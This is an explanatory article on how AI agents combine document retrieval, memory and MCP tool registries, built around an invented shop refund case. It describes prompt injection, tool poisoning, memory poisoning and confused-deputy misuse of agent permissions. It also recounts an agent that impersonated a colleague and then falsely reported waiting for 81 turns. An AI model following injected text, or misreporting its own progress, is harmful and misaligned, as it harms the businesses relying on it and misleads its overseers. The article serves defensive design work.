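# Retrieval, memory and tool registries in AI agents: reliability and safety

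## How an agent combines retrieval, memory and a tool registry

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model receives text, chooses an action and gets the result back as more text. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software stops it. A chatbot only writes replies, but an agent can also search a company's files, resume work from last month's session, and call programs that send emails or move money.

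Agents that do this kind of work usually draw on three stores: documents, agent memory and a tool registry. Documents are texts that people wrote for their own use, such as manuals and policies. The agent reaches them through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers or acts. Agent memory is information the agent stores in one session and retrieves in a later one. The part that holds plans, workflows and records of past attempts is called planning memory. Tools are functions outside the model that the agent can call, such as a search, a database write or a payment. The agent or its software finds them in a list called a tool registry.

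The model receives everything from these stores as text in its input. At step t that input holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved passages Dₜ, the recalled memories Mₜ, the tool descriptions Tₜ and the history hₜ of the task so far. The model uses this input to produce an action aₜ. The software carries out the action, obtains a result oₜ, and adds both to the history, so that hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ). A wrong result at step two is therefore still in the input at step nine. Labels can mark one block as policy and another as an old note, but the labels are also text, and no separate channel carries verified facts.

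Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) as a way to answer questions, with no actions involved. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a Wikipedia lookup, which is close to the loop that agents still run. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its API, so that a model could return a function's name and arguments in a fixed format instead of in prose. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. MCP is now a widely used open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate programs, known as MCP servers. Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. The project that maintains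 MCP opened an official registry of servers in September 2025.

A refund at an invented online shop shows how an agent combines retrieval, memory and a tool registry. The shop's customer-service agent has three tools: `issue_refund` sends money back to the customer's card, `issue_store_credit` adds the amount to her shop account, and `cancel_order` stops an order before it ships. Until Wednesday, the shop refunded to the card for 60 days after delivery. It then cut that to 30 days, with store credit from day 31 to day 60. On Thursday, a customer wants her money back for a $120 pair of headphones that arrived 45 days ago. Under the new policy, she should get $120 of store credit.

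### Documents

Before any customer writes in, software prepares the shop's documents for search by cutting each one into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The passages and their embeddings, usually with a title and a date, form the index, which is the searchable copy of the documents. The shop's software rebuilds the index on Sunday nights, so on Thursday it still holds the 60-day rule. That rule is now stale information, meaning a document, memory, plan or tool description that was once correct and no longer is.

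Cutting a document into passages can also separate related information. If the 30-day rule ends up in one passage and the sentence about store credit in the next, a search may return only one of them.

When the customer's message arrives, the model writes a query, something like "refund period headphones", and the embedding model turns it into a list of numbers q. The software scores every passage p by how closely the two lists point in the same direction, commonly with the cosine similarity

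sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

and places the best few passages in the model's input. Many systems add keyword matching, or a second model that re-sorts the top results. A clumsy query can miss the policy altogether, and a sensible one can still rank a marketing page above it. The score also has no term for time. Suppose Sunday's run adds the new policy and nobody deletes the old one. The two versions differ in a handful of words, so they get nearly the same score, and the old one can easily come out on top.

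The model can still misread the passages it retrieves. It can overlook the date on a passage, or apply a rule for unopened goods to all goods.

### Memory and saved plans

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. Any information from June that the agent needs about this customer must be stored outside the model, and software must put it back into the input.

Agents write to memory in one of two ways. Some have a tool for saving notes, and the model decides during the conversation what to keep. Others wait until the session ends, then use another model call to summarize the transcript in a few lines. The shop's agent uses the second method. In June the customer returned a kettle and asked for the money on her card "this time", because she was about to move abroad. The summary left out the move, and the stored note became "prefers refunds to card, does not want store credit".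 Writing the note turned a remark about one order into a standing preference, and later steps are unlikely to correct it.

An agent recalls notes from memory much as it searches documents. The software either loads every note filed under the customer's account or ranks notes by similarity to the current request and loads the top few. It can fetch a note about the wrong person if two people share an account, or leave out the note that matters. Unlike policies, which tend to have someone assigned to revise them, notes in an agent's memory mostly have no one to keep them current, unless the developers built in an expiry date or a review.

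The agent also saved a plan in August, after a successful refund: look up the order, confirm that delivery was within 60 days, call `issue_refund` for the full price, and send a confirmation. Reusing the plan saves several steps and their searches. But the plan includes the 60-day limit without a link to the document the limit came from, so it will still use the old limit after the index is updated with the new policy on Sunday night.

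Even a correct memory can lead to a wrong answer. The customer may really prefer her card, but that doesn't affect whether the shop owes her a card refund on day 45. The model's input contains both her preference and the text that is relevant to that question, and the model has to distinguish between them.

### Tools

The model can only write a request to run `issue_refund`, which other software then carries out. To write a valid request, it needs a tool definition containing the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and a schema for its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's final July text, also allows a display title, a schema for the output and "annotations" about the tool's behaviour. To register the refund tool, a developer adds its definition to the shop's MCP server. The description might be "refund an order to the original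 payment method", and the schema might require an order number as text and an amount as a number. A vague description can cause errors. If the developer describes `issue_store_credit` as a tool that "refunds the customer", the model has little basis for choosing between it and `issue_refund`.

The MCP client, which is the agent's side of the connection, sends the server a `tools/list` request, receives the tool definitions and places them in the model's input. This works for three tools, but three thousand descriptions would leave little room for anything else. The software therefore uses tool retrieval, which searches the registry for the few tools to show the model for the task at hand, often with the same similarity score that ranks passages. This search may miss the right tool. Names can also clash, because a tool's name needs to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each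 offer a tool named `search`. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart.

The server may return a different list of tools depending on the agent's authorisation, which gives the shop a simple form of control. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to pay out money, the server can leave `issue_refund` off the list.

The model names a tool and fills in its arguments, and the client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server checks the arguments, runs the function and returns a result. If the tool doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If the call fails inside the tool, for example because a date is in the wrong format or a business rule is broken, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The client should show these failures to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

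The schema check rejects an amount that is missing or written out in words, but it accepts a refund of 120 that the policy forbids, because 120 is a valid number. To block that refund, the shop would have to write the 30-day rule into the refund function itself. A call on day 45 would then fail with an explanation, and the model could offer store credit instead. Under the standard, a person should also always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients should show the user the arguments before sending them. In such documents, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement, so an agent that pays out refunds without human oversight can still conform.

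### From the old policy to a wrong payment

On Thursday the model's input contains a passage with the 60-day rule, a note that the customer wants the money on her card, a plan that ends in `issue_refund`, and the descriptions of three working tools. The order record shows delivery 45 days ago, which is within the 60-day limit. The model calls `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount 120. The server finds both arguments valid and sends the money, and the result comes back with `isError` set to false. That value means the payment went through, but nobody was asked whether the shop owed the refund.

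Most of the components worked as designed. The search found the passage that best matched the query, and the model compared two numbers correctly. The passage and the plan agree, which looks like corroboration, but the plan's number came from the same document a month earlier, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The mistake can also persist after the index is updated. When the session ends, the software may record the case as another successful refund, this time on day 45. On Monday the index will contain the new policy, but the planning memory could then contain both a plan and a recent precedent that contradict it.

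A wrong action is a tool call that does not do what the task required because the agent chose the wrong tool, passed the wrong arguments or made the call at the wrong time. The refund in this example used the wrong tool. A refund of $1,200 would have had the wrong argument, and calling `cancel_order` an hour after the parcel left the warehouse would have been at the wrong time. Unsafe tool use is a tool call that causes harm or exceeds what the user authorised, whether through error or attack. The two categories only partly overlap. A needless search is wrong but harmless, while the refund was both wrong and unsafe because the shop paid $120 in cash that it owed only as credit.

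Because the contents of all the stores end up as text in one input, an outsider who can write to any of them can attack the agent. A prompt injection is text in material the agent reads, such as a line in a returned-goods form, that the model treats as an instruction. In tool poisoning, the attacker places that text in a tool's description. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content that an agent stores and later acts on. Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. The specification partly addresses this risk by requiring clients to treat tool annotations, such as a publisher's claim that a tool is "read-only", as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

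Risk also has to be judged for the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that reads customer records may be harmless alone, and so may one that sends email. But an agent that has both, and also reads messages from strangers, can send the records to a stranger.

### The official MCP registry

The shop wrote its own three tools and lists them in a private registry, which belongs to a single organisation. For parcel tracking, it might prefer a courier's MCP server, which it could look for in a public registry, open to outside publishers. The official one is the MCP Registry. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* names Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among its backers and describes it as a repository of metadata. Each entry gives a server's name, description and location, and how to start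 it. The code is stored elsewhere, on package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, on Docker Hub, or on the publisher's own machines, reached through a web address.

Publishers must prove that they control the name they use. Each name starts with a domain name in reverse order. To publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`, someone must log in to GitHub as alice. To publish under `com.example`, the owner of example.com must place a cryptographic key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Ordinary members of a GitHub organisation can no longer publish or overwrite entries under its name; only its owners can, according to the Model Context Protocol's authentication guide.

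A further check links the registry entry to its package. According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, an npm package must include the server's name in its description file, and a PyPI package must include it in its README, where it may be in a hidden comment. This makes it hard for someone to list another person's package as their own. An entry for a prebuilt MCPB bundle must also include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The registry does not verify the hash and leaves that to the client at installation.

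Once a version is published in the Model Context Protocol registry, only its status field can change, for example to "deprecated" or "deleted". According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, publishers cannot delete a server and must submit any other change as a new version with a new version string. These fixed records help a client that requests an exact version, but they help less when a client requests the version marked "latest". According to Model Context Protocol's guide to versions, that mark can move with each publication, and a version whose string the registry cannot parse always receives it.

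These checks cover only who published an entry and whether it has changed. None of them compares a server's description with its behaviour. The registry doesn't scan code for security problems, and relies on the package registries and the marketplaces that copy its data to do so. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work at all, but they leave up servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities.

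A server can also change while its registry entry stays the same. Suppose the courier's entry gives a web address. The agent gets the tool descriptions from the server at that address, through `tools/list`, each time it needs them, so the courier can rewrite them at any time without changing the registry. The courier can also lose control of the domain. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that the security company Ox Security gathered hostnames from three public registries and found that over 2% no longer resolved and that some were for sale. Anyone who buys one of those can run their own server at the address in the registry.

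The project intends the official registry for marketplaces and company registries, which add ratings, scans or a selection of their own. Agents are not supposed to read it directly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests that these marketplaces and company registries copy the data about once an hour, and the official registry has no guarantee of uptime or data durability. When the maintainers take down a malicious server, its metadata stays readable with the status "deleted", so a marketplace that copies hourly can go on offering the server for up to an hour, and one that ignores the status field can offer it indefinitely. More than a year after its launch, the registry is still labelled a preview, with a warning that breaking changes or data resets may occur.

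### The July 2026 revision

The current version of the MCP standard dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. Some of these are repeat downloads by automated builds, but the total is large enough that a change to the standard affects a great many agents.

The largest change is that MCP no longer has sessions. Under the November 2025 version, a client first opened a session and then sent its identifier with every request, which tied the client to one copy of the server, according to Model Context Protocol's notes on the release candidate. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as a way to improve reliability and scale. The change also requires the model to keep track of some of the state. If a task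 takes several calls, such as a product return with three items, the server issues an identifier for the open return, and the model has to repeat it in each later call. The project found that this works better than keeping the state hidden from the model. However, the model has one more argument to get wrong, and an identifier can expire while a copy of it remains in the agent's memory.

The way a server requests input from the user during a call has also changed. Previously, the server sent its question over a connection that had to stay open. Now it returns an `input_required` result containing the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The shop could use this to have an employee confirm each refund above $100. How much that helps depends on what the prompt shows. Thursday's refund would have looked fine with only the order number and the amount, but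 the employee might have questioned it if the prompt had also shown the delivery date and the date of the policy.

The revision treats staleness directly in the case of tool lists. A client that keeps a copy of a list saves a request each time it needs the tools, but the copy can go out of date just as the policy index did. Servers could already send a notice when their tools changed. Many clients and servers, however, had difficulty keeping open the long-lived connection that such notices need, as McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, argued when she proposed the remedy. Each list now comes with a field named `ttlMs`, for "time to live" in milliseconds. A client may treat the list as fresh while

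now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the moment the list arrived. With the value 300,000, the example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), that comes to five minutes. A value of zero makes the list stale at once. If a change notice does arrive, it overrides the timer.

The `ttlMs` field is a hint. The server may change its tools before the time is up, and a client may keep using an expired list if it fails to fetch a new one, though SDKs differ on this. The official Python SDK never serves an expired list after a failed fetch, and it caps `ttlMs` at 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Its servers send zero by default.

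McCaffrey acknowledged that a misconfigured or malicious server could set a very long period and keep clients on an old list, but she judged the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint or fetch the list again when they suspect a change. That reasoning holds for changes that cause errors. If the shop adds a required "reason" to `issue_refund`, an agent with the old list sends a call without one, gets an error and has reason to fetch the list again. But if the shop changes only the description, from "use within 60 days of delivery" to "use within 30", the old call still works and the client has no reason to suspect a change.

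MCP does less to keep policies current than it does for tools. A document that a client reads as an MCP "resource" comes with a `ttlMs`, which sets how long it counts as fresh, but the results of tool calls don't have to carry one. If the shop's agent finds its policies through a search tool, as many agents do, the passages arrive without a `ttlMs`, though the server may attach a last-modified date. Neither field makes the shop rebuild its index before Sunday.

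Authorisation is now stricter, mainly in how clients verify which service issued their credentials. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that MCP still has to support identities for agents themselves, so that an agent gets only some of its user's permissions. For example, an agent using a shop clerk's login can issue any refund the clerk can.

One of the smaller changes affects payments. Earlier versions let a client resume a broken connection and collect the response it had missed. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that if the response stream breaks, the client must now send the call again as a new request with a new number. Repeating a search adds only a second or two. With `issue_refund`, the first call may already have paid when the connection broke, and the server would treat the second as a new refund, so the customer could get $240.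 The shop can prevent this by having its payment function refuse a repeat refund for the same order. A publisher can also annotate a tool as idempotent, meaning that a repeated call has no further effect. Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* mentions this as one of the behaviours that annotations cover. The client would have to trust such an annotation from an outside server, whereas the shop can check the code of its own payment system.

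## What can be calculated before an agent is run

A shop can estimate some of the risks of a refund agent before running it, using only a few inputs, such as how often each part of the agent works and how often the shop changes its policies. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and of those that researchers have compared with data, some were much more accurate than others.

### Compounding errors

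Suppose the agent's search returns the right passage 95% of the time and its memory returns the right notes 95% of the time. The model then picks the right tool 90% of the time and fills in the arguments correctly 95% of the time. These rates are only illustrative; later experiments measure some of the real ones. If the four parts fail independently, one full cycle succeeds with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

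and five cycles in a row succeed with probability 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.27. An agent whose parts all work at least nine times in ten would finish little more than a quarter of its five-cycle tasks.

If each of an agent's N steps succeeds with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is pᴺ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this formula only as a baseline, because the formula assumes that every step is necessary, that failures are independent and that errors are never repaired.

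Failures often share a cause. In the shop, the old 60-day rule was in both the index and the saved plan, so search and memory failed on the same request. For the same four failure rates, fewer cycles fail when failures coincide. The rates alone therefore give only a range for the success of one cycle, from 75% if no two failures ever coincide to 90% if every other failure happens when the tool choice is also wrong. The chance that five cycles all succeed is between 0 and 90%.

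Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose half are easy, with 95% success per cycle, and half are hard, with 59%. The average is still 77%, but the chance of five successful cycles in a row is 42%, compared with 27% if all requests were equally difficult. Nearly all of these successful runs are on easy requests. The agent also appears to get more reliable as a run goes on. Among runs without an error so far, success per cycle rises from 77% in the first cycle to 90% in the fifth, only because most of the hard requests have already failed.

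This effect complicates a well-known estimate by Ord (2025), who proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time would then reach 80% only on tasks about a third as long, and 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that settling the question takes repeated runs of the same task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success rates across task lengths as a declining risk.

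Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, ran 19 models five times on each of 467 synthetic tasks that require calls to web services. The weakest model passed 68.5% of its runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed all five runs on about 15% of the tasks. It actually passed all five on 42%, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

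Wan and colleagues also tested the compounding formula directly. They built chains of up to 20 subtasks and predicted the pass rate for each chain length by multiplying the pass rates of the separate subtasks. For chains of two, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the formula predicted 41.4%, but the models achieved 74.4%. These figures leave out two groups of chains in which no model passed many of the tasks.

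Part of that gap comes from the grading, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. A chain passes if the last subtask and any earlier steps it depends on are right, so an agent could skip some of the others. Successful runs on the cleaner 20-subtask chains used a median of 14 calls. The other likely reason is that a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the later parts too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so it shows that the formula was wrong for these chains but not how wrong it would be for a task in which all 20 steps matter. Length still lowered the success rate, which was 93% for single subtasks.

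Recovery can change the result just as much. If the agent notices and repairs half of its failed cycles, success per cycle rises from 77% to about 89%, and five cycles in a row succeed 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues work through a longer example with made-up rates. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run that contains an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. Without repairs, about 10% of runs are still running after 100 steps. If an error also has a 0.25 chance of repair at each step, about 60% are still running.

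It is harder to establish how often real agents make such repairs. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't give a recovery rate. But it suggests that adding more evidence to the input won't help much if nothing makes the agent check it.

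A single error can affect a whole run. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Counting those turns as 81 independent failures would badly misdescribe the run. Attempts at recovery can also do damage, as when an agent repeats a refund that has already gone through.

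### How long a stored fact stays current

A search can find the best match in an index and still return an outdated rule, so part of the risk in retrieval depends on how often the index is rebuilt. Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* derives the relevant formula for search engines, which face the same problem with their copies of web pages.

Let a fact change at random moments, r times a month on average, and let the shop copy it into the index every T months. The chance that the copy is still correct at age t is e^(−rt). Averaging over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the copy is current:

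(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With one change a month and weekly re-indexing, rT is 7/30, or about 0.23, and the copy is current about 89% of the time on average. The probability that it is current falls from 100% just after a rebuild to 79% just before the next one. Nightly re-indexing would raise the average to 98%. When rT is small, the copy is out of date for roughly rT/2 of the time, so halving the interval roughly halves that share.

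An answer often needs several facts, and their rates of change add up. If a refund decision uses three facts that change independently, each once a month, all three are correct in the index only 72% of the time.

The formula treats page changes as a Poisson process, in which changes occur independently at a steady average rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted distribution. Daily visits over four months couldn't reveal much about pages that changed several times a day or once a year. Cho and Garcia-Molina also noted that pages updated on a regular schedule might not fit.

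Company policies may well change on a schedule. If the shop changes a rule on one Monday morning each month and rebuilds its index on Sunday nights, the index is wrong for nearly seven days out of 30, so it is current only 77% of the time. If the shop makes the change on a Sunday afternoon instead, the index is almost always current, even though the rate of change and the rebuild interval are the same. A shop that knows when its policies change would do better to rebuild the index on those days than to rely on the average.

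Cho and Garcia-Molina also found that copying fast-changing items more often can be a waste. In one example, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the system can make five copies a day in total. To keep the largest share of items current, it should never copy the item that changes five times a day, because each copy goes out of date too soon. For an agent, that is a reason to look up stock levels with a live tool instead of storing them in an index. However, the calculation gives every item equal weight, while a shop would probably accept a hundred outdated product pages to keep its refund policy right.

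If nobody rechecks a memory, the chance that it is still valid keeps falling with its age t as e^(−rt), where r is the average rate at which the remembered fact changes. At one change a month, the chance falls to one half after about three weeks and to 5% after 90 days. A customer's preference that changes every two years on average has an 88% chance of still being valid after 90 days, so a single expiry period for all memories makes little sense.

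Saved plans tend to go out of date faster than single notes because they rely on several things at once. If a plan depends on four policies or tool descriptions that each change every two months, it has an even chance of being out of date after about ten days. Such calculations can estimate when stored information will be wrong, but finding out how often an agent acts on it requires experiments.

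### Crediting a tool search for more than luck

Before the model can choose a tool, the software has to show it one. Developers often judge tool retrieval by its hit rate, the share of tasks for which the list contains at least one relevant tool. A long list will often contain one by chance. If R of the N tools in a registry are relevant and the software picks K tools at random, the chance of at least one hit is

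P_random = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, apply this to a set of 58 tools, of which four are relevant to the task. A random list of five contains a relevant tool 31% of the time, and a random list of 20 does so 83% of the time. A search with a 90% hit rate is therefore nearly three times as good as chance on the short list, but only 1.09 times as good on the long one.

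The result changes if the task needs a particular tool, or all four of them:

| Tools shown, of 58 | At least one of four relevant tools | All four relevant tools | One particular tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 0.001% | 9% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.05% | 17% |
| 20 | 83% | 1.1% | 34% |

The first column greatly overstates success for an agent that must look up an order, check its delivery date and then pay. It counts a list with only the payment tool as a hit, although an agent given that list would have to skip the checks. A developer should decide what counts as success before comparing a search with chance.

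Repantis and colleagues measure the gain over chance in bits, as log₂(P_observed / P_random). Each additional bit doubles the search's success rate relative to a random list. When the software shows the model all 58 tools, the gain is zero however good the search is, because a random list of 58 also contains every tool. Repantis and colleagues suggest that this explains why agents with many tools choose badly. The calculation can't establish that, because it covers only which tools are listed, and a model may still pick the right one from all 58.

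Their small test with documents suggests that retrieving more of them can reduce a model's accuracy. On 50 classification questions, raising the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 100 increased the hit rate of a keyword search from 94% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 50%. At 100 documents, random selection would have scored a hit about 99% of the time. Fifty questions are too few to estimate the size of the drop precisely, and the model had ten times as much text to read, which may fully explain the drop.

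In larger registries, a list of a given length is less likely to contain the right tool by chance. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) pooled 370 tools, with one correct tool per request. A list with a fixed length of 50 contained the right tool 90.8% of the time, against 14% for a random list of the same length. A program that they trained to adjust the length of the list reached 90.3% while showing about seven tools on average.

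The measure shouldn't become a target, though. If a registry has one correct tool, a 20-tool list that includes it 90% of the time gets the same score as a 10-tool list that includes it 45% of the time. The longer list is more useful, because the model can't call a tool that isn't on its list. Comparing a high hit rate with the chance rate is a good check, but the list's length should depend on how much harm a missing tool would do.

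### What embeddings can rank

Many tool searches rank by embeddings, and an embedding has a fixed length, called its dimension. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this length limits which lists a search can produce. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query ranks exactly those k first, with a gap of at least 2γ between their similarity scores and the rest. The dimension d must then satisfy

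d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof bounds the number of queries that fit into the space. Every set of documents needs its own query, and queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, because closer ones would rank the documents too similarly. A space with few dimensions has room for only a limited number of points that far apart.

A registry of 58 tools contains 424,270 possible sets of four. With a gap of 0.2 in the scores, the formula requires at least six dimensions. For lists of ten from 1,000 tools, it requires at least 23. The embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so this bound is no obstacle for an ordinary tool registry. It becomes serious for long lists from huge collections, where a list of 1,000 from a million documents needs at least 3,296 dimensions, more than some of the tested models have.

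Embedding models have failed even on a very small collection of documents. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short documents, each listing what one person likes, and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results, and no model found all of them in its top 20. But when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test, 12 dimensions were enough, so the number of dimensions can't explain this failure.

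Later work supports the same conclusion. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed by the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent findings that geometry is not the main difficulty in Weller and colleagues' test. It also shows that training a model to place queries correctly can be hard even when a good arrangement exists. A high embedding dimension is therefore not evidence that a tool registry's search works well.

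The alternatives to embedding search have their own weaknesses. A standard keyword search scored almost perfectly on the original test, but its score on the 46 documents fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents together and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. With a few dozen tools, letting a model read every description may work better than an embedding search, though it makes the input longer.

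### Borrowed authority

This section has so far assumed that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how someone can get a program to do something they don't have permission to do themselves. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

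An agent is in the same position if it has permissions an outsider lacks, its actions depend on text the outsider can influence, and the software that runs its tools checks only the agent's permissions. The shop's agent meets all three conditions. It can issue refunds, it reads messages from customers, and the payment server accepts any valid request with the agent's credentials.

The agent is harder to protect than the compiler because its model receives all its input as one text, so a stranger's words can change which action the agent takes as well as supply facts. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, which its developers could have checked against the user's own permissions. Wang and colleagues trace how outside data can influence the agent's actions through retrieved content, stored memories and tools.

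The routes differ in when the text takes effect. A planted document takes effect when a search retrieves it. The model reads a tool's description whenever the software shows it the tool, even if the model never calls that tool. A stored memory can pass from a session with few permissions to one with many. For example, if the agent saves a customer's message as a note and later reads it while working for a manager, the customer's words reach an agent with the manager's permissions.

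An MCP server that acts with its own credentials for many callers is in "the classic confused-deputy position", according to Kearns (2026) in *MCP in production*. In his example, the model passes a shopping cart's identifier with each call. Knowing the identifier doesn't prove that the caller may use the cart, so the server has to check who owns the cart every time. This check protects one customer's cart from another customer's agent, but it doesn't help when the right agent, with the right credentials, follows a stranger's instructions.

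The argument proves that misuse is possible, but measuring how often it succeeds requires attack experiments. If an attack works on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an outsider who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Repeated attempts on the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, as the results on repeated tasks suggest, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, a 2% success rate offers little protection if an attacker can easily keep trying.

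The possible loss is easier to bound than its probability. Suppose the refund function pays up to $100 per order without approval, and the shop allows 200 refunds a day. An outsider in full control of the agent could cost the shop $20,000 a day. If the function pays only for the logged-in customer's own orders, and only once per order, a customer can take at most the price of what she bought. That limit holds whatever the model reads, provided the function takes the customer's identity from the login and not from an argument the model fills in. Some designs also try to keep instructions separate from data, and researchers have tested several of them.

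## Experiments on choosing and calling tools

The estimate for the refund agent assumed that the model picks the right tool 90% of the time. Experiments suggest that this is realistic when the list of tools is short and the customer says plainly what she wants. Models do considerably worse with hundreds of tools or an indirect request. The experiments also help show whether an agent failed because the search left out the right tool or because the search returned it and the model picked another.

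### How researchers build and score a benchmark

A tool-use benchmark consists of tools, requests and a record of the calls that would fulfil each request. For *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) started with web services from the RapidAPI marketplace. They ran each service with different inputs and discarded the services that failed or returned nothing useful. They also rewrote descriptions to match how the tools behaved. One description read only "Get price (symbol)" and didn't mention that the tool returns at most 50 items per page. Finally, they removed most duplicates so that each request would have one clear answer.

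A language model then wrote tasks that combine these tools, mostly with three to ten calls each. When a call needed the result of an earlier one, the researchers designed the chain by hand and the model filled in the details. After automatic and human checks, the benchmark had 1,228 tools and 5,670 requests in ten fields, such as travel, finance and email.

For the headphones, the recorded solution might have the agent look up the order, search for the refund policy and call `issue_store_credit` with the amount 120. The retrieval score is the share of these three tools that the search returns to the model. The strictest score for the model's choice is exact match, which requires the model to call those three tools and no others. A milder score, inclusion, gives credit for each needed tool the model calls and ignores extra calls. A separate score compares the arguments with the recorded ones.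 To score completion, a second language model compares the agent's final answer with the recorded answer.

These scores can differ. On clearly worded requests with independent calls, Claude 4 gave the right final answer 90.5% of the time but called exactly the right tools only 84.6% of the time. When it answered correctly without calling exactly those tools, it may sometimes have known the answer from training or found it another way. Either is fine for a question about an airport, but a model has to call a tool to pay a refund, so a benchmark that scores only final answers is of little use for judging agents that take actions.

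The clean-up also makes the benchmark easier than a live registry, where some descriptions are wrong and some tools no longer work.

### What happens as the registry grows

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a gateway that Alibaba Cloud runs between agents and thousands of tools. They first used ToolBench, a public collection of web services, and showed every tool to the model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. The share of cases in which it selected the right tool fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640, so the error rate nearly tripled. At 640 tools, every search method tested did better than showing the model every tool.

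Alibaba's own tool descriptions are so long that models soon ran out of room for them all. The descriptions of 120 tools for managing private networks took up more than 166,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) in some models. Gemini 3 Flash had room for 774 of Alibaba's tools, GPT-5.2 for 270 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 125, while Alibaba's Security Center alone has more than 900. In the selection test, the descriptions no longer fitted into the model's input once the registry reached 752 tools.

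At 3,616 tools, Li and colleagues compared four searches, each of which produced a list of 15. Keyword search alone found the right tool least often, for 67.7% of requests. The other three did better:

| Search method | Right tool on the list | Model selects the right tool | Right selections when it is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and keywords combined | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Embeddings alone | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
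| Search model trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

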